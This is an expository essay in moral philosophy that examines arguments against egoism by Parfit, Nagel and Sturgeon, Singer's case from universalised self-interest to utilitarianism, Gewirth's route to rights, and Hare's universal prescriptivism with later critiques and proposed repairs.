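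In 1984 Parfit raised a different objection to egoism. Egoists care about who gets a benefit but not about when, so they think that people should pay into a pension even if they feel no desire for one yet. If egoists say that the time does not matter because only the amount of good does, then it should not matter who receives the good either. If they say instead that reasons depend on one's own point of view, someone could reply that reasons depend on one's *present* point of view, so that a person who does not now care about old age has no reason to save for it. Egoists therefore owe some explanation of why it matters who gets a benefit but not when. This objection makes egoism awkward to defend, but it does not show that the view is contradictory.

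Rachels's principle is also stronger than universalisability, which doesn't specify what differences are relevant. A mother who feeds her daughter before a hungrier child might justify this by saying that the daughter is hers. If that is a relevant difference, the egoist can ask why "it is my own hunger" isn't one too. If it is not, Rachels's argument counts against the mother as well as the egoist.

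### Nagel's practical solipsism

Moore assumed that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to prove it in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He started from the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A bully who considers it honestly will realise that he would resent such treatment, not merely dislike it, because he would think that his tormentor had a reason to stop. He will find it hard to maintain that this reason would exist only because he was the victim.

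Nagel could not rely on universality alone to defeat the egoist, because he built universality into the definition of a reason. As Buckland explains in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction*, Nagel defined a reason as a predicate *R* such that, for every person *p* and every event *A*, if *R* is true of *A*, then *p* has a prima facie reason to promote *A*, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. The agent-neutral "relieves someone's hunger" fits this definition, and so does the agent-relative "relieves *p*'s hunger". Nagel's argument was that nobody can accept agent-relative reasons, which he then called subjective, as complete without losing sight of other people's reality:

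1. If I am only one person among others who are equally real, I can describe my whole situation impersonally, as the situation of a certain person. The description loses nothing except the information that this person is me.
2. When I judge that I have a reason to eat, I accept a justification for eating, and this can move me to eat.
3. Suppose the reason is purely subjective. When I judge impersonally that a certain hungry person has a reason to eat, I accept no justification for wanting that person to eat.
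4. So something in my first-person judgement has no impersonal counterpart. In my practical thinking, I treat myself as a different kind of thing from everybody else.
5. This does not happen if the reason is objective, so that anyone's hunger gives everyone a reason to relieve it. So all reasons must be objective, or must at least have objective reasons corresponding to them.

Nagel called the mismatch in step 4 of this argument "dissociation" and the outlook behind it "practical solipsism". A practical solipsist may fully believe that other people have minds, but she is solipsistic in how she treats justifications. In *Nagel's Internalism*, Adrian Piper explains why it is not enough to say that the impersonal judgement begins to move her once she adds "and that person is me". If the impersonal judgement already contained the justification and did not move her, then the justification cannot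 be what moves her now.

Nagel makes a parallel argument about prudence earlier in the book. Someone who sees no reason today to prevent next month's toothache fails to regard the present as just one time among others. An egoist who saves for a pension avoids this mistake, but if both arguments work, he makes a similar one when he ignores strangers, because he fails to regard himself as just one person among others. Korsgaard also connects Nagel's conclusion with Moore's, that whatever is good for me must be good absolutely.

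Nicholas Sturgeon criticised Nagel's argument in a 1974 paper, which William Thomas summarises in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026). Sturgeon's most damaging objection concerns two assumptions that Nagel needs but does not state. The first is that a judgement about reasons can move me only if I recognise that it is about my own reasons, or can infer something about my own reasons from it. The second is that when I judge impersonally I must set aside my knowledge of who I am. Together they imply that *no* impersonal judgement can move anyone, whatever sort of reason it concerns, so the mismatch that Nagel found in subjective reasons would affect objective ones too.

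If Nagel gives up the second assumption, his argument fails in a different way. Sturgeon gives the example of a baseball player who believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second, and who knows that he is that runner. Together with this knowledge, the impersonal belief can motivate him to try, even if the reason is purely subjective and gives the opposing pitcher no reason to let him succeed.

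Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion without these assumptions. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows everything about everyone's experience and controls what everyone does. Knowing that A's and B's experiences are equally real, the observer has no reason to make A favour A. Thomas argues that if the observer then "jumps" into A's mind, nothing new comes to light, because the observer already knew that A feels like A. So the thought "this happiness is mine" contains no information that could create a reason.

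This is ingenious, but an egoist will question the starting point. If egoism is true, the observer already knows that A has a reason to favour A and that B has a reason to favour B, but has neither reason because the observer is neither person. No new fact is needed after the jump, because there is now an agent to whom one of the old facts applies. The egoist can answer Nagel's original argument in the same way. He can accept that the drowning stranger is as real as he is, and has as strong a reason to want rescue as he would have in the stranger's place, and deny only that the stranger's reason is also *his*.

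Thomas reports that Nagel abandoned the argument in light of Sturgeon's criticisms, though according to *Practical objectivity, freedom and a realistic autonomy* he had already begun to revise his view of reasons by the time he wrote the book's preface. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), Nagel still defended objectivity in ethics, but within limits. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he held that one person's severe headache gives everybody a reason to want that person relieved of it, whereas a strong wish to climb Kilimanjaro gives other people little reason to care whether the climber reaches the top. This still conflicts with egoism, since an egoist gives a stranger's headache no weight in itself. But Nagel now relied on what pain is like rather than on a general proof that everyone shares all reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) quotes him granting that everyone's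 good is equally important from an impersonal point of view, and then asking whether having our own lives to live is "fundamental to human rationality".

### The person who makes no moral judgements

Shakespeare's Macbeth is not a philosophical egoist, because he does what he himself thinks wrong. Before the murder he lists the reasons against it, including that he is Duncan's kinsman, subject and host, and he never claims that they are mistaken. Universalisability places some constraint on him, because he cannot consistently condemn another host who kills a guest for a crown and excuse himself.

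An amoralist, by contrast, declines to judge any act right or wrong. Singer distinguishes people who live by mistaken ethical standards from people who live by none. A habitual liar who believes, for whatever reason, that lying is right still lives by ethical standards, because he is prepared to defend what he does. Someone who can offer no justification for what she does lives by none, even if she keeps every conventional rule. Medlin likewise described a man who intends to look after himself and claims nothing about what anyone ought to do. Medlin thought this man's indifference to morals may be wicked, but that it is "not a perverse morality".

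Like Mackie's strong man who stops calling his conduct right, this man makes no moral judgements and so breaks no rule. Universalisability can still show how much he has given up. If he kills a king, he cannot say that the king deserved it or that he has a right to the throne. When the king's sons come for him, he can fight them or run, but he cannot accuse them of wronging him. He may use moral language to manipulate people who take it seriously, but then he is only pretending to make a judgement. Showing that he would not apply it to himself exposes the pretence without refuting anything he believes.

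Most people who are indifferent to morality still think that they have reasons. Someone who thinks that his hunger gives him a reason to eat, simply because it is hunger, must accept that another person's hunger gives that person a reason to eat. Consistency requires no more of him than this, which makes him a universal rational egoist, not an altruist. But it would take a great deal of discipline to avoid making moral judgements. If he complains that a thief had no right to take his wallet, rather than saying only that he wants it back, he has made a moral judgement and must accept the same judgement about any wallet he steals.

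## Singer's argument that universalised self-interest leads to utilitarianism

Singer accepts that a gatherer who thinks all gatherers may keep their fruit holds a consistent universal principle. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), he explains why nobody has yet derived a generally accepted theory from the universal aspect of ethics, though philosophers from the Stoics to Hare and Rawls have tried. A minimal description of that aspect fits theories that contradict each other, and if someone adds to the description until only one theory fits, critics will accuse them of smuggling in their own beliefs. So Singer claims only that universality gives a "persuasive, although not conclusive" reason for a broadly utilitarian position. He also invites readers who reject his view of ethics to treat the whole chapter as a statement of the book's assumptions.

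His argument begins with the gatherer at what he calls a pre-ethical stage. She knows nothing about ethics and has to decide whether to eat all her fruit or share it. It then goes roughly like this:

1. At the pre-ethical stage, only her own interests are relevant to her choice.
2. To think ethically, she must judge from a universal point of view.
3. From that point of view, her interests cannot count for more than other people's simply because they are hers.
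4. So, in place of her own interests, she must now consider the interests of everyone her choice affects.
5. So she must weigh up all these interests and do whatever is most likely to maximise them.

Singer adds that a person need not calculate like this every time they act. They might do it only when choosing general principles to live by.

Premise 3 follows from universality because of the words "simply because". They rule out one reason for her to favour herself, which is that she is this person and not somebody else. She can still appeal to any reason that other people could use too, such as having found the tree. To reach premise 4, Singer needs the stronger claim that no such reason is any good and that only interests bear on the choice.

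### What the third edition changed

Singer rewrote the passage for the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*. The gatherer now belongs to a group that lives on food from a forest, and finds a particularly good fruit tree while alone. Singer replaces interests with preferences and calls the resulting view preference utilitarianism: people should do whatever, on balance, furthers the preferences of those affected. He also describes in more detail how she starts to think ethically. She puts herself in the other people's position by taking on their preferences, imagining how hungry they are and how much they would enjoy the fruit. This is the third stage in Mackie's account of universalisation, and Mackie denied that the meaning of moral words commits anyone to it.

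The conclusion is weaker too. Singer drops the phrase "persuasive, although not conclusive" and now says that universality provides a ground "for at least starting with a broadly utilitarian position". In 1993 the gatherer *must* choose the act with the best consequences, whereas in 2011 ethics only "points towards" that act, and she weighs everyone's preferences "unless there are some other ethically relevant considerations". This condition is a large concession, because a gatherer who believes in finders' rights thinks there are other considerations.

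Singer also grants that hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at happiness rather than satisfying preferences, is just as universal. Universality therefore does not decide between it and preference utilitarianism. Hedonistic utilitarians can cite research on lottery winners, who got what they badly wanted but were not significantly happier than before once the elation had passed. A preference utilitarian can reply that only the preferences of calm, well-informed people should count, and that a poet might knowingly choose a less happy life in order to write great poetry. In the preface to the same edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer says he has lost confidence that preference utilitarianism alone can answer some questions about killing and creating lives, such as whether bringing a new being into existence can make up for the death of a similar one.

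### Why only interests count at the start

In the second edition, premise 1 is true almost by definition, because Singer uses "interests" so broadly that whatever could attract someone who knows nothing of ethics counts as one of her interests. In the third edition, Singer is more cautious and says that this person's own preferences are "perhaps" the only thing relevant at this stage.

Singer's broad definition of interests does not require him to think people are naturally selfish, and he doesn't. In *The Expanding Circle*, his book on the evolution of ethics, Singer (1981) rejected Rousseau's picture of early humans as solitary wanderers and argued that parents' tendency to provide for their offspring is older than ethics. A gatherer at the pre-ethical stage may therefore want her daughter to eat more than she wants to eat herself, and Singer counts that desire among her interests. When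 she universalises, she must give the same weight to every other parent's equally strong desire, and then see which distribution of food satisfies these desires most.

Singer's argument treats a mother's devotion to her daughter as a desire from the beginning, and other desires can outweigh it. She might instead think that she wants to feed the child because she has a reason to, namely that this is her child. If she universalised that thought, she would conclude that all parents have a special reason to feed their own children, which is an agent-relative principle and gives her no total to maximise. Singer could say that a person in "a complete ethical vacuum" has no such thoughts about reasons. But then he has chosen a starting point from which only a theory about satisfying desires could emerge.

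### Gewirth's route from needs to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth also began with an agent who is thinking only about what she needs, and he ended with rights. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is, in outline:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
2. She cannot achieve purposes in general without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods.
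3. So she must hold that she has a right to them. Otherwise she would be accepting that other people may take them away.
4. What entitles her to this right is only that she is an agent with purposes, so she must accept that every such agent has it too.

Gewirth and Singer would often give the gatherer the same advice. Like Singer, Gewirth thinks she should give up the fruit if she can spare it and somebody will starve without it. They disagree when many small benefits compete with one person's basic needs. Suppose the gatherer herself will starve without the fruit, and a large crowd of well-fed people would each enjoy a taste. Singer's view implies that a large enough crowd could in principle outweigh her, while Gewirth thinks she keeps her right however large the crowd is.

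Most critics of Gewirth have attacked step 3. The gatherer can want others to leave her the means of life, and fight anyone who doesn't, without thinking that they have a duty to do so. She has then claimed no right for step 4 to extend to other people. Singer's argument avoids this difficulty because he asks her to extend only her desires. But Gewirth's example still matters for premise 5, because it shows that universalising an agent's own needs can lead to limits on what people may do to each other, without any requirement to maximise anything.

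### What equal weight requires

In chapter 2 of *Practical Ethics*, Singer turns premise 3 into the principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires people to give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone their actions affect. If X would lose more from an act than Y would gain, it is better not to do it, even if the person deciding cares more about Y. Singer compares the principle to a pair of scales that weighs interests regardless of whose they are. After an earthquake, rescuers might relieve a doctor's pain first so that she can treat the other victims, but her pain gets no extra weight.

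The principle does not depend on people being equal in any ability. Singer imagines a society that gives everyone an intelligence test. People who score above 125 may own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 become slaves. This society sorts people by their own scores, so the fact that intelligence varies within every race is no objection to it. Singer objects that intelligence has nothing to do with most of the interests that slavery frustrates, such as avoiding pain, having enough to eat and enjoying the company of friends and family.

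Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims when he has only two shots of morphine left. One is in agony from a crushed leg, and the other is in slight pain from a gashed thigh. If each gets one shot, the first victim will still be in considerable pain. The second shot would relieve her more than it would the other victim, so Singer thinks she should have both.

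Here the unequal treatment makes the two victims more equal, because both end up in slight pain. This usually happens because of declining marginal utility, which means that the more of something people have, the less a little more of it helps them. Fifty extra grams of rice a day matter a great deal to someone living on 200 grams, but hardly at all to someone who already has a kilo.

In Singer's other earthquake case, the result is less equal. Victim A has already lost a leg and is about to lose a toe from her remaining foot. Victim B has an injured leg that doctors could save. The doctors have enough medical supplies for only one of them. If A gets the supplies, each victim ends up with one leg. If B gets them, B recovers completely and A loses the toe. Losing a leg is worse than losing a toe, so Singer would treat B, even though A is already worse off and treating B widens the gap between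 them.

Many people will agree with him about the leg. Ingmar Persson, in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* (1993), accepts that the decision may be unobjectionable but points out that, whenever only one of two people can be helped, the principle requires helping whoever would gain more, even if the difference is tiny and that person is already far better off. Persson finds it strange that a principle of *equality* should imply this. He argues that nobody ultimately deserves a better life than anyone else, because people's achievements depend in the end on genes and upbringing that they did not choose. Justice therefore requires that lives be as equal in value as possible. He combines this with a principle of benevolence, since equality alone would be satisfied by making the better off worse off. On this impartial view, everyone's interests matter, but their total is not all that matters.

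Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, observes that giving equal weight to interests may not mean giving equal weight to people. Singer can usually put a child before a rat because the child has richer and more complex interests. By the same reasoning, a creative genius may have richer interests than an ordinary person. Whether the genius should then get better treatment depends on what makes a life go well. If only the amount of pleasure matters, the genius has no special claim, but if the highest intellectual achievements are worth far more than other satisfactions, some people's interests will count for very little beside those of others.

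The leg and toe case also shows that Singer's principle already requires people to compare the size of gains and losses and go with the larger. Premise 5 takes this method from the pre-ethical stage, where the gatherer chooses between her own desires. She might put up with hunger this afternoon for the sake of a feast tonight, which makes sense because she will be at the feast. Singer has her keep the same method when she moves to everyone's interests, although the people who go hungry may no longer be the people who eat. Universality does not require her to keep it, and giving everyone equal weight is compatible with other ways of combining their interests.

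### Who has the burden of proof

Singer argues that even if his case for utilitarianism is inconclusive, it can shift the burden of proof. He calls utilitarianism "a first base that we reach by universalising self-interested decision making", and holds that anyone who wants to go beyond it by adding rights or ideals must give good reasons. Until they do, we have some grounds for remaining utilitarians.

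It is not obvious that universalising self-interest leads first to utilitarianism. The gatherer began by doing what best served her own interests. The simplest way to universalise that decision is to say that everyone should decide in the same way, which is universal egoism. To reach utilitarianism, she has to keep maximising but replace her own interests with everyone's. She may have good reasons to do so, such as that other people's hunger is just like hers. But if the position we reach first has the advantage, that position seems more likely to be egoism.

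Utilitarianism is also not a smaller commitment than other moral theories. Most of them accept that other people's interests matter and that it is good to further them. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, for example, listed a duty to benefit others alongside duties such as keeping promises. Utilitarians differ from Ross in claiming that nothing else matters in itself, and it isn't clear why Ross should have to disprove this before they have argued for it. In *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, Skelton makes a similar point about Sidgwick, to whom Singer later turned for a different foundation. Skelton argues that Ross can agree that we should aim at the general good, but not that we should aim only at it.

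Singer's better argument for the presumption is that utilitarianism takes less for granted. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, he writes that we all know what preferences are, whereas natural rights and human dignity are less tangible, so claims about them are harder to assess. He also rejects critics' appeals to intuitions, however widely shared, because these may be products of evolution and so unreliable. Promises are as familiar as preferences, though, and "we ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible" is no more tangible a claim than "we ought to keep our promises". An opponent can also ask Singer where the "ought" in his own principle comes from, if not from an intuition.

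### The argument of *The Expanding Circle*

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that equal consideration of interests is the only rational basis for ethics because all its rivals fail, which is a stronger claim than one that only shifts the burden of proof. His example is a tribe that gathers nuts. One member says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers, and the others ask her why. If she hopes to convince the whole group, she cannot reply that this arrangement benefits her. She can say that great warriors deserve more nuts, since that principle would give the same share to any equally good fighter and would reduce her own share if her skills declined. Singer calls this kind of reason disinterested.

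He then extends disinterestedness into the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. In his example, a man has promised to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. The man imagines living each of the five lives in turn, once with the dinner and once with the visit, and asks which series of lives he would prefer. Singer credits this method to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and to Hare. The father's disappointment is greater than the combined regrets of the three friends and the man's own loss of enjoyment, so the man should visit his father. Their relationship matters only because it affects how disappointed the father will be.

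Imagining the lives as a series gives some support to adding interests up, because a single person goes through all the gains and losses. But someone facing such a series might prefer one with a lower total and no terrible life in it. The warrior's principle is also a problem for the extension, because it is disinterested by Singer's own account but does not give equal weight to everyone's interest in nuts.

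Singer must therefore eliminate the alternatives, beginning with egoism. He grants that disinterested egoism is a possible and consistent ethical position, but asks why a group of rational beings should adopt it. Anyone who answers that everyone does better that way is a hypothetical egoist in Medlin's sense, and is really aiming at the good of all. If the egoist says instead that egoism is simply right, Singer thinks she is either expressing a personal preference, which should count alongside everyone else's, or claiming that there are moral truths independent of what anybody wants. Following Mackie, he rejects such truths because objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

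He uses the same argument against the rules that people should keep promises and never kill the innocent, and against justice and human rights as independent principles. Thirty years later, in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, he uses it against a gatherer who claims a right to the fruit because she found it, one who says she deserves it for her work, and one who thinks everybody is entitled to an equal share of what nature provides.

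Singer's own principle faces the same choice. If "weigh everyone's preferences equally" only expresses his preference, it should count as one preference among many and cannot also be the rule for counting them. If it is true whatever anybody prefers, there is at least one moral truth of the kind he finds mysterious, and there may be others. Singer replies that his principle needs only the facts that we have interests and are rational enough to see that our own are no more important than other people's. The universal egoist can accept those facts and, as in the reply to Nagel, still deny that a stranger's interests give her a reason to act.

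Treating moral convictions as preferences also distorts them. Suppose a woman in a slave-owning society thinks slavery wrong. Singer would weigh her objection alongside the slaves' desire for freedom and the owners' desire for cheap labour. But she does not think slavery is wrong *because* it upsets her, and she would not expect it to become more acceptable if she stopped minding. She thinks the owners' desire should not count in slavery's favour at all. She may be mistaken, but to show this Singer would have to argue against what she believes, not just count how strongly she feels.

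A further difficulty is that the need to justify oneself to one's tribe explains why people would be disinterested within it, but not why they should extend the same concern to outsiders. Singer quotes a biblical law that allows the Israelites to keep people from other nations as slaves for life but forbids them to treat fellow Israelites in the same way. He remarks that this law could be recommended disinterestedly to Israelites, but hardly to Canaanites. His answer is that reasoning is like an escalator, on which someone who means to travel a few metres may find it difficult to get off before the end. This is somewhat plausible as history. France, for example, abolished its ban on foreigners inheriting property in 1790, partly restored it within a few years, and dropped it again in 1819. But it adds little as an argument, because a person who limits her concern to her tribe has made a mistake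 only if outsiders' interests already matter equally.

Singer has since become less sure of the premise he used to rule out rivals to utilitarianism. In his 2011 preface to *The Expanding Circle*, he writes that he would now be more open to the idea that there are objective truths in ethics. If there are, a defender of promises or rights may be stating one, and Singer can no longer dismiss the claim as merely a preference. Even in 1981, he limited his conclusion to what a group should choose as its shared morality, and treated what it is rational for any one person to do as a separate question.

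## Hare's attempt to derive utilitarianism from moral language

Singer offers a persuasive but inconclusive reason for utilitarianism, whereas Hare wanted a proof. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that people who use words like "ought" in their ordinary sense, make no mistakes in reasoning and know all the relevant non-moral facts will reach the same moral conclusions, and that those conclusions will be utilitarian. He imagined "archangels", beings with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses such as partiality to themselves. As Sobel explains in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, Hare thought that archangels would never disagree in their moral judgements. Hare did not believe in moral facts, and thought this agreement would come from logic and the meanings of the words.

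Hare called his account of moral language universal prescriptivism. Munzer summarises it in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* as the view that moral judgements are universalisable, that they prescribe rather than describe facts or merely express feelings, and that they override other judgements, such as aesthetic ones. Hare used only the first two features to argue for utilitarianism.

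A judgement is prescriptive if nobody can sincerely accept it and then fail to act on it when the occasion arises. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes Hare's example of two hotels. I can agree that one faces the sea and still book the other, because I may not like looking at the sea. But if I agree that it is the *better* hotel and then choose the other at the same price, I did not mean what I said. Hare thought that "I ought to visit my father" works like "better". One objection is that people often fail to do what they sincerely think they ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare first replied that such people are psychologically unable to act, or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

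Hare also held that accepting a prescription is the same thing as having a preference. So on his view, a person who judges that she ought to do something has a preference about every case of that kind, including those in which she is the one affected by the act.

### The motorist and the bicycle

Hare had used this idea in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), in an example where A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A, but if he says that he *ought* to, he must also accept "Let C put me into prison", which he is unlikely to do. Even if B owed nothing to anyone, he would have to accept that he should go to prison if he were ever in A's situation. This argument makes it hard for B to say that he ought to imprison A, but it doesn't show how he should weigh his own loss against A's.

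*Moral Thinking* supplied a method for this. Hare's example is a motorist who can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, which its owner would mildly dislike. The motorist reasons as follows:

1. He tries out the judgement that he ought to move the bicycle. Because the judgement is universal, it also covers an imagined situation in which he is the cyclist, with the cyclist's character, beliefs and desires as well as his bicycle.
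2. Because the judgement is prescriptive, he now prefers that the bicycle be moved in the imagined situation too.
3. He knows exactly how much the cyclist minds, so he knows that he would mind just as much in the cyclist's place. Hare claimed that he can't fully know this without *now* having an equally strong preference that the bicycle stay where it is in the imagined situation.
4. He therefore has two conflicting preferences about the imagined situation, and both are his own. He should settle the conflict as he would if he owned both the car and the bicycle, by acting on the stronger preference.
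5. If his wish to park is stronger than the cyclist's aversion, his judgement survives and he ought to move the bicycle. If it is weaker, he has to give the judgement up.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard called the principle in step 3 "conditional reflection". Suppose the motorist's wish to have the bicycle moved has strength 5 and the cyclist's aversion to this has strength 2. If the cyclist does the reasoning, he starts with his aversion of 2, acquires a preference of 5 for having the bicycle moved in the case where he is the motorist, and also concludes that it ought to be moved. Hare's method is supposed to give everyone the same answer, whichever position they start from. It assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared on a single scale, which Hare more or less took for granted.

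Gale raises the familiar objection that universalisability alone does not require equal weight, since a judge could consistently give motorists' wishes double weight in every parking dispute. Some of Hare's remarks trace equal weight to universality alone, but in the argument of *Moral Thinking* it comes mostly from steps 3 and 4. The motorist acquires a preference exactly as strong as the cyclist's, then treats it and his original preference as he would any two wishes of his own. Hare's argument therefore depends heavily on whether conditional reflection is true and whether the acquired preferences really conflict.

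### A teacher and two waiting students

The problem with step 4 appears when an act affects more than two people. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, describes a teacher who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. The students have arrived and dislike waiting, but the teacher would much rather cycle to the office than drive. The strength of preference for the teacher cycling is +4 for the teacher, −3 for John and −2 for Mary. These add up to −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell the teacher to drive.

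Following Hare, the teacher imagines being John and then being Mary. By conditional reflection, he acquires a preference of −3 about the first imagined situation and of −2 about the second. He now has three preferences, and it may seem that he only has to add them up.

G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) pointed out that these preferences don't conflict. My wishes to eat a cake and to lose weight conflict because they concern the same choice. The teacher, however, prefers to cycle in the actual situation, and prefers not to have a cycling teacher in two situations that will never occur. If he cycles, he satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others. Rabinowicz calls this the no-conflict problem.

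The motorist avoids the problem because, in steps 1 and 2, he extends his own preference to the imagined situation before comparing anything. His wish to park and his acquired aversion then both concern the case in which he is the cyclist, so they conflict. For this reason Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, thinks that Schueler misread Hare. But the same procedure gives the wrong result for the teacher. He extends his +4 to the situation in which he is John, where it outweighs −3, and then to the situation in which he is Mary, where it outweighs −2. His judgement that he ought to cycle survives both tests, although the students' preferences together outweigh his. A thousand students with preferences of −3 wouldn't change the result, because he would compare his preference with theirs one at a time.

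Elstein notes that the procedure can also block an act that utilitarians would require. Suppose the agent and one other person each want something done with strength 3, and a third person opposes it with strength 4. The total is +2, but the agent's preference loses when he imagines being the third person, so he cannot judge that he ought to do it. At least by this route, then, cases with many people do not reduce to conflicts within one person as cases with two do, contrary to what Hare had said.

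### Persson's veil and its rivals

Persson suggested that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The economist John Harsanyi had used this veil of ignorance in his own argument for utilitarianism. The teacher's expected satisfaction from cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives.

The veil gives the utilitarian answer, but Hare did not want to use it. He was trying to show what follows from clear thinking with full information, and, as Persson admitted, the veil requires the teacher to ignore something he knows. Rabinowicz adds that premises a person only pretends to accept can support only a pretended conclusion. A veil may be a fair way to choose, but someone who uses it for that reason has already decided to be fair, and Hare had hoped to derive fairness from the meaning of "ought". In his reply to Persson,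 Hare tried to fill the gap in another way, which Rabinowicz and Elstein find unsatisfactory.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair in 1996. The teacher begins with the preferences (+4, −3, −2) about the three situations. A moral judgement must be the same for all three, so his new preferences must have the form (*x*, *x*, *x*). They argued that he should choose the value of *x* that changes his original preferences as little as possible, just as people who learn something new should revise their beliefs no more than they have to.

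If he measures the change in the ordinary geometrical way, he squares the difference between *x* and each original preference, adds the squares and takes the square root. The sum of the squares is 29 when *x* is 0, 30 when *x* is −1, and lowest, at 28⅔, when *x* is −1/3, the average of the three preferences. The average always minimises this distance, so the teacher's universal preference is negative whenever a utilitarian would say that he shouldn't cycle.

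There are other ways to measure the size of a change, though, and they lead to different results:

| How the teacher measures change | *x* for the teacher's case (+4, −3, −2) | *x* for another case (+6, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, from the squared differences | −1/3 | +1 |
| The sum of the differences, unsquared | −2 | 0 |
| The largest single difference | +1/2 | +1 1/2 |

With the third measure, the teacher should cycle after all. With the second, the +6 in the other case could rise to +600 without changing the result. Only the first measure always agrees with utilitarianism. Rabinowicz finds this puzzling and says he can't explain it, because squaring gives extra weight to large differences and so seems to reflect a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share. Elstein suggests that people already average in this way when their own wishes conflict, letting a very strong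 wish count in proportion to its strength. This may be true, but it is a reason to apply an individual's way of choosing to a group, and that reason doesn't come from universalisability.

The proposal also requires a measure that gives the three situations equal importance. Suppose the teacher cares three times as much about the actual situation as about each imagined one. With squared differences, his best uniform preference is (12 − 3 − 2)/5 = +1.4, so he cycles. He still meets the formal requirement, because he accepts the same judgement for all three situations. Rabinowicz thinks that favouring the actual situation would go against the spirit of universalisability. But if doing so breaks no rule of logic or language, Hare's critics can say that impartiality has been added here as an extra premise.

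Rabinowicz now prefers a proposal that Elstein suggested to him, which stays closer to Hare. The teacher applies universalisability to each of his preferences separately, before reaching any overall judgement. He acquires a preference of −3 for the case in which he is John and extends it back to the actual situation. He does the same with Mary's −2. All three preferences now concern the same choice, so they conflict, and he balances them to get −1.

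It isn't obvious why the teacher should extend each preference separately. Only moral judgements need to be universal, and a wish that a teacher would hurry up is not a moral judgement. Elstein answers that when the teacher takes a preference into account in moral thinking, he treats it as a moral reason, and a reason in one case must be a reason in every relevantly similar case. This makes the proposal coherent, but it means the teacher must already regard every affected person's preferences as moral reasons, with weights equal to their strengths. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why rational people should regard preferences as the only relevant considerations. Elstein replies that Scanlon has to show why there should be others, which places the burden of proof where Singer did. A gatherer who believes in finders' rights could reply that Hare was supposed to show that she had misused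 the word "ought", and that she shouldn't have to prove her own view first.

In 1988, Zeno Vendler suggested that the no-conflict problem was an illusion. According to Vendler, when the teacher imagines being John, he imagines the actual situation from John's point of view, not a different situation. The "I" that moves from one point of view to another has no content of its own, so all the preferences concern the same situation. Rabinowicz argues that this solution creates a worse problem. Conditional reflection is plausible because people care about themselves, including in situations they may never be in. I care about the person I am, and if "I" is only an empty point of view, it is unclear why I should care what happens when that point of view is John's. Elstein thinks that Vendler's metaphysics is compatible with Hare's argument, but that Vendler's own version of the argument depends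 on a substantive principle of impartiality.

### Would I want what a sadist wants?

Hare's case for conditional reflection begins with suffering. Someone in agony wants it to stop. It is plausible that I don't fully grasp what agony would be like for me if I don't care whether I would go through it. Hare extended this thought to all preferences and supported it with a claim about the word "I". He thought that to call a person "I", even in imagination, is partly to take that person's side. If I suppose that I am the man being beaten, I can't treat his wish for the beating to end as I might treat a stranger's.

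The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Hare's example of Napoleon, who badly wanted to win the battle of Waterloo. If supposing that I am Napoleon meant adopting his wishes completely, I could never accept that men like him ought to lose. Hare needs the weaker claim that I must give Napoleon's wish some weight in proportion to its strength, and do the same for everyone else at Waterloo. But it is hard to see how the meaning of "I" could require exactly this much sympathy.

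The sadist is a clearer counterexample. I know that if I were a sadist I would want to hurt people, but knowing this doesn't make me want to succeed in hurting them, even in that imaginary case. As Rabinowicz puts it, I don't endorse a hypothetical preference that I now judge to be corrupted. Elstein gives less dramatic examples. I know that I would want heroin if I were a willing addict, and that I would want to eat a lot of crisps if I wrongly thought them healthy, but I don't now want to get either in those circumstances. So I can know what I would want without wanting it, at least when the want is mistaken.

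Elstein responds by restricting the principle. When I imagine being someone, I take that person's *interests* as mine, and what the person wants is usually the best guide to these. Suppose I imagine preferring strawberry ice cream to chocolate but mixing up the tubs. I would then ask for the chocolate tub, but I now want to be given strawberry in that case. Similarly, he thinks that if I imagine being a sadist, I want to be treated rather than given victims. He allows that an incurable sadist's wishes might count for something, though they would very rarely outweigh the victim's.

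The restriction makes conditional reflection more plausible, and it changes what Hare could prove. Under the resulting theory, people should satisfy interests, or well-informed preferences, rather than whatever people happen to want. The restriction also raises the question of what counts as a mistake. The buyer with the wrong tub has a belief that anyone can recognise as false, but a sadist's only mistake may be to think cruelty worth enjoying. If I set his preference aside because I think it bad, I am assuming a value judgement that Hare's method was supposed to derive. And if I may correct other people's preferences by my own values, so may a strict puritan who thinks that other people's pleasures do them no good. If I may correct only errors of fact and logic, the sadist's preference probably still counts.

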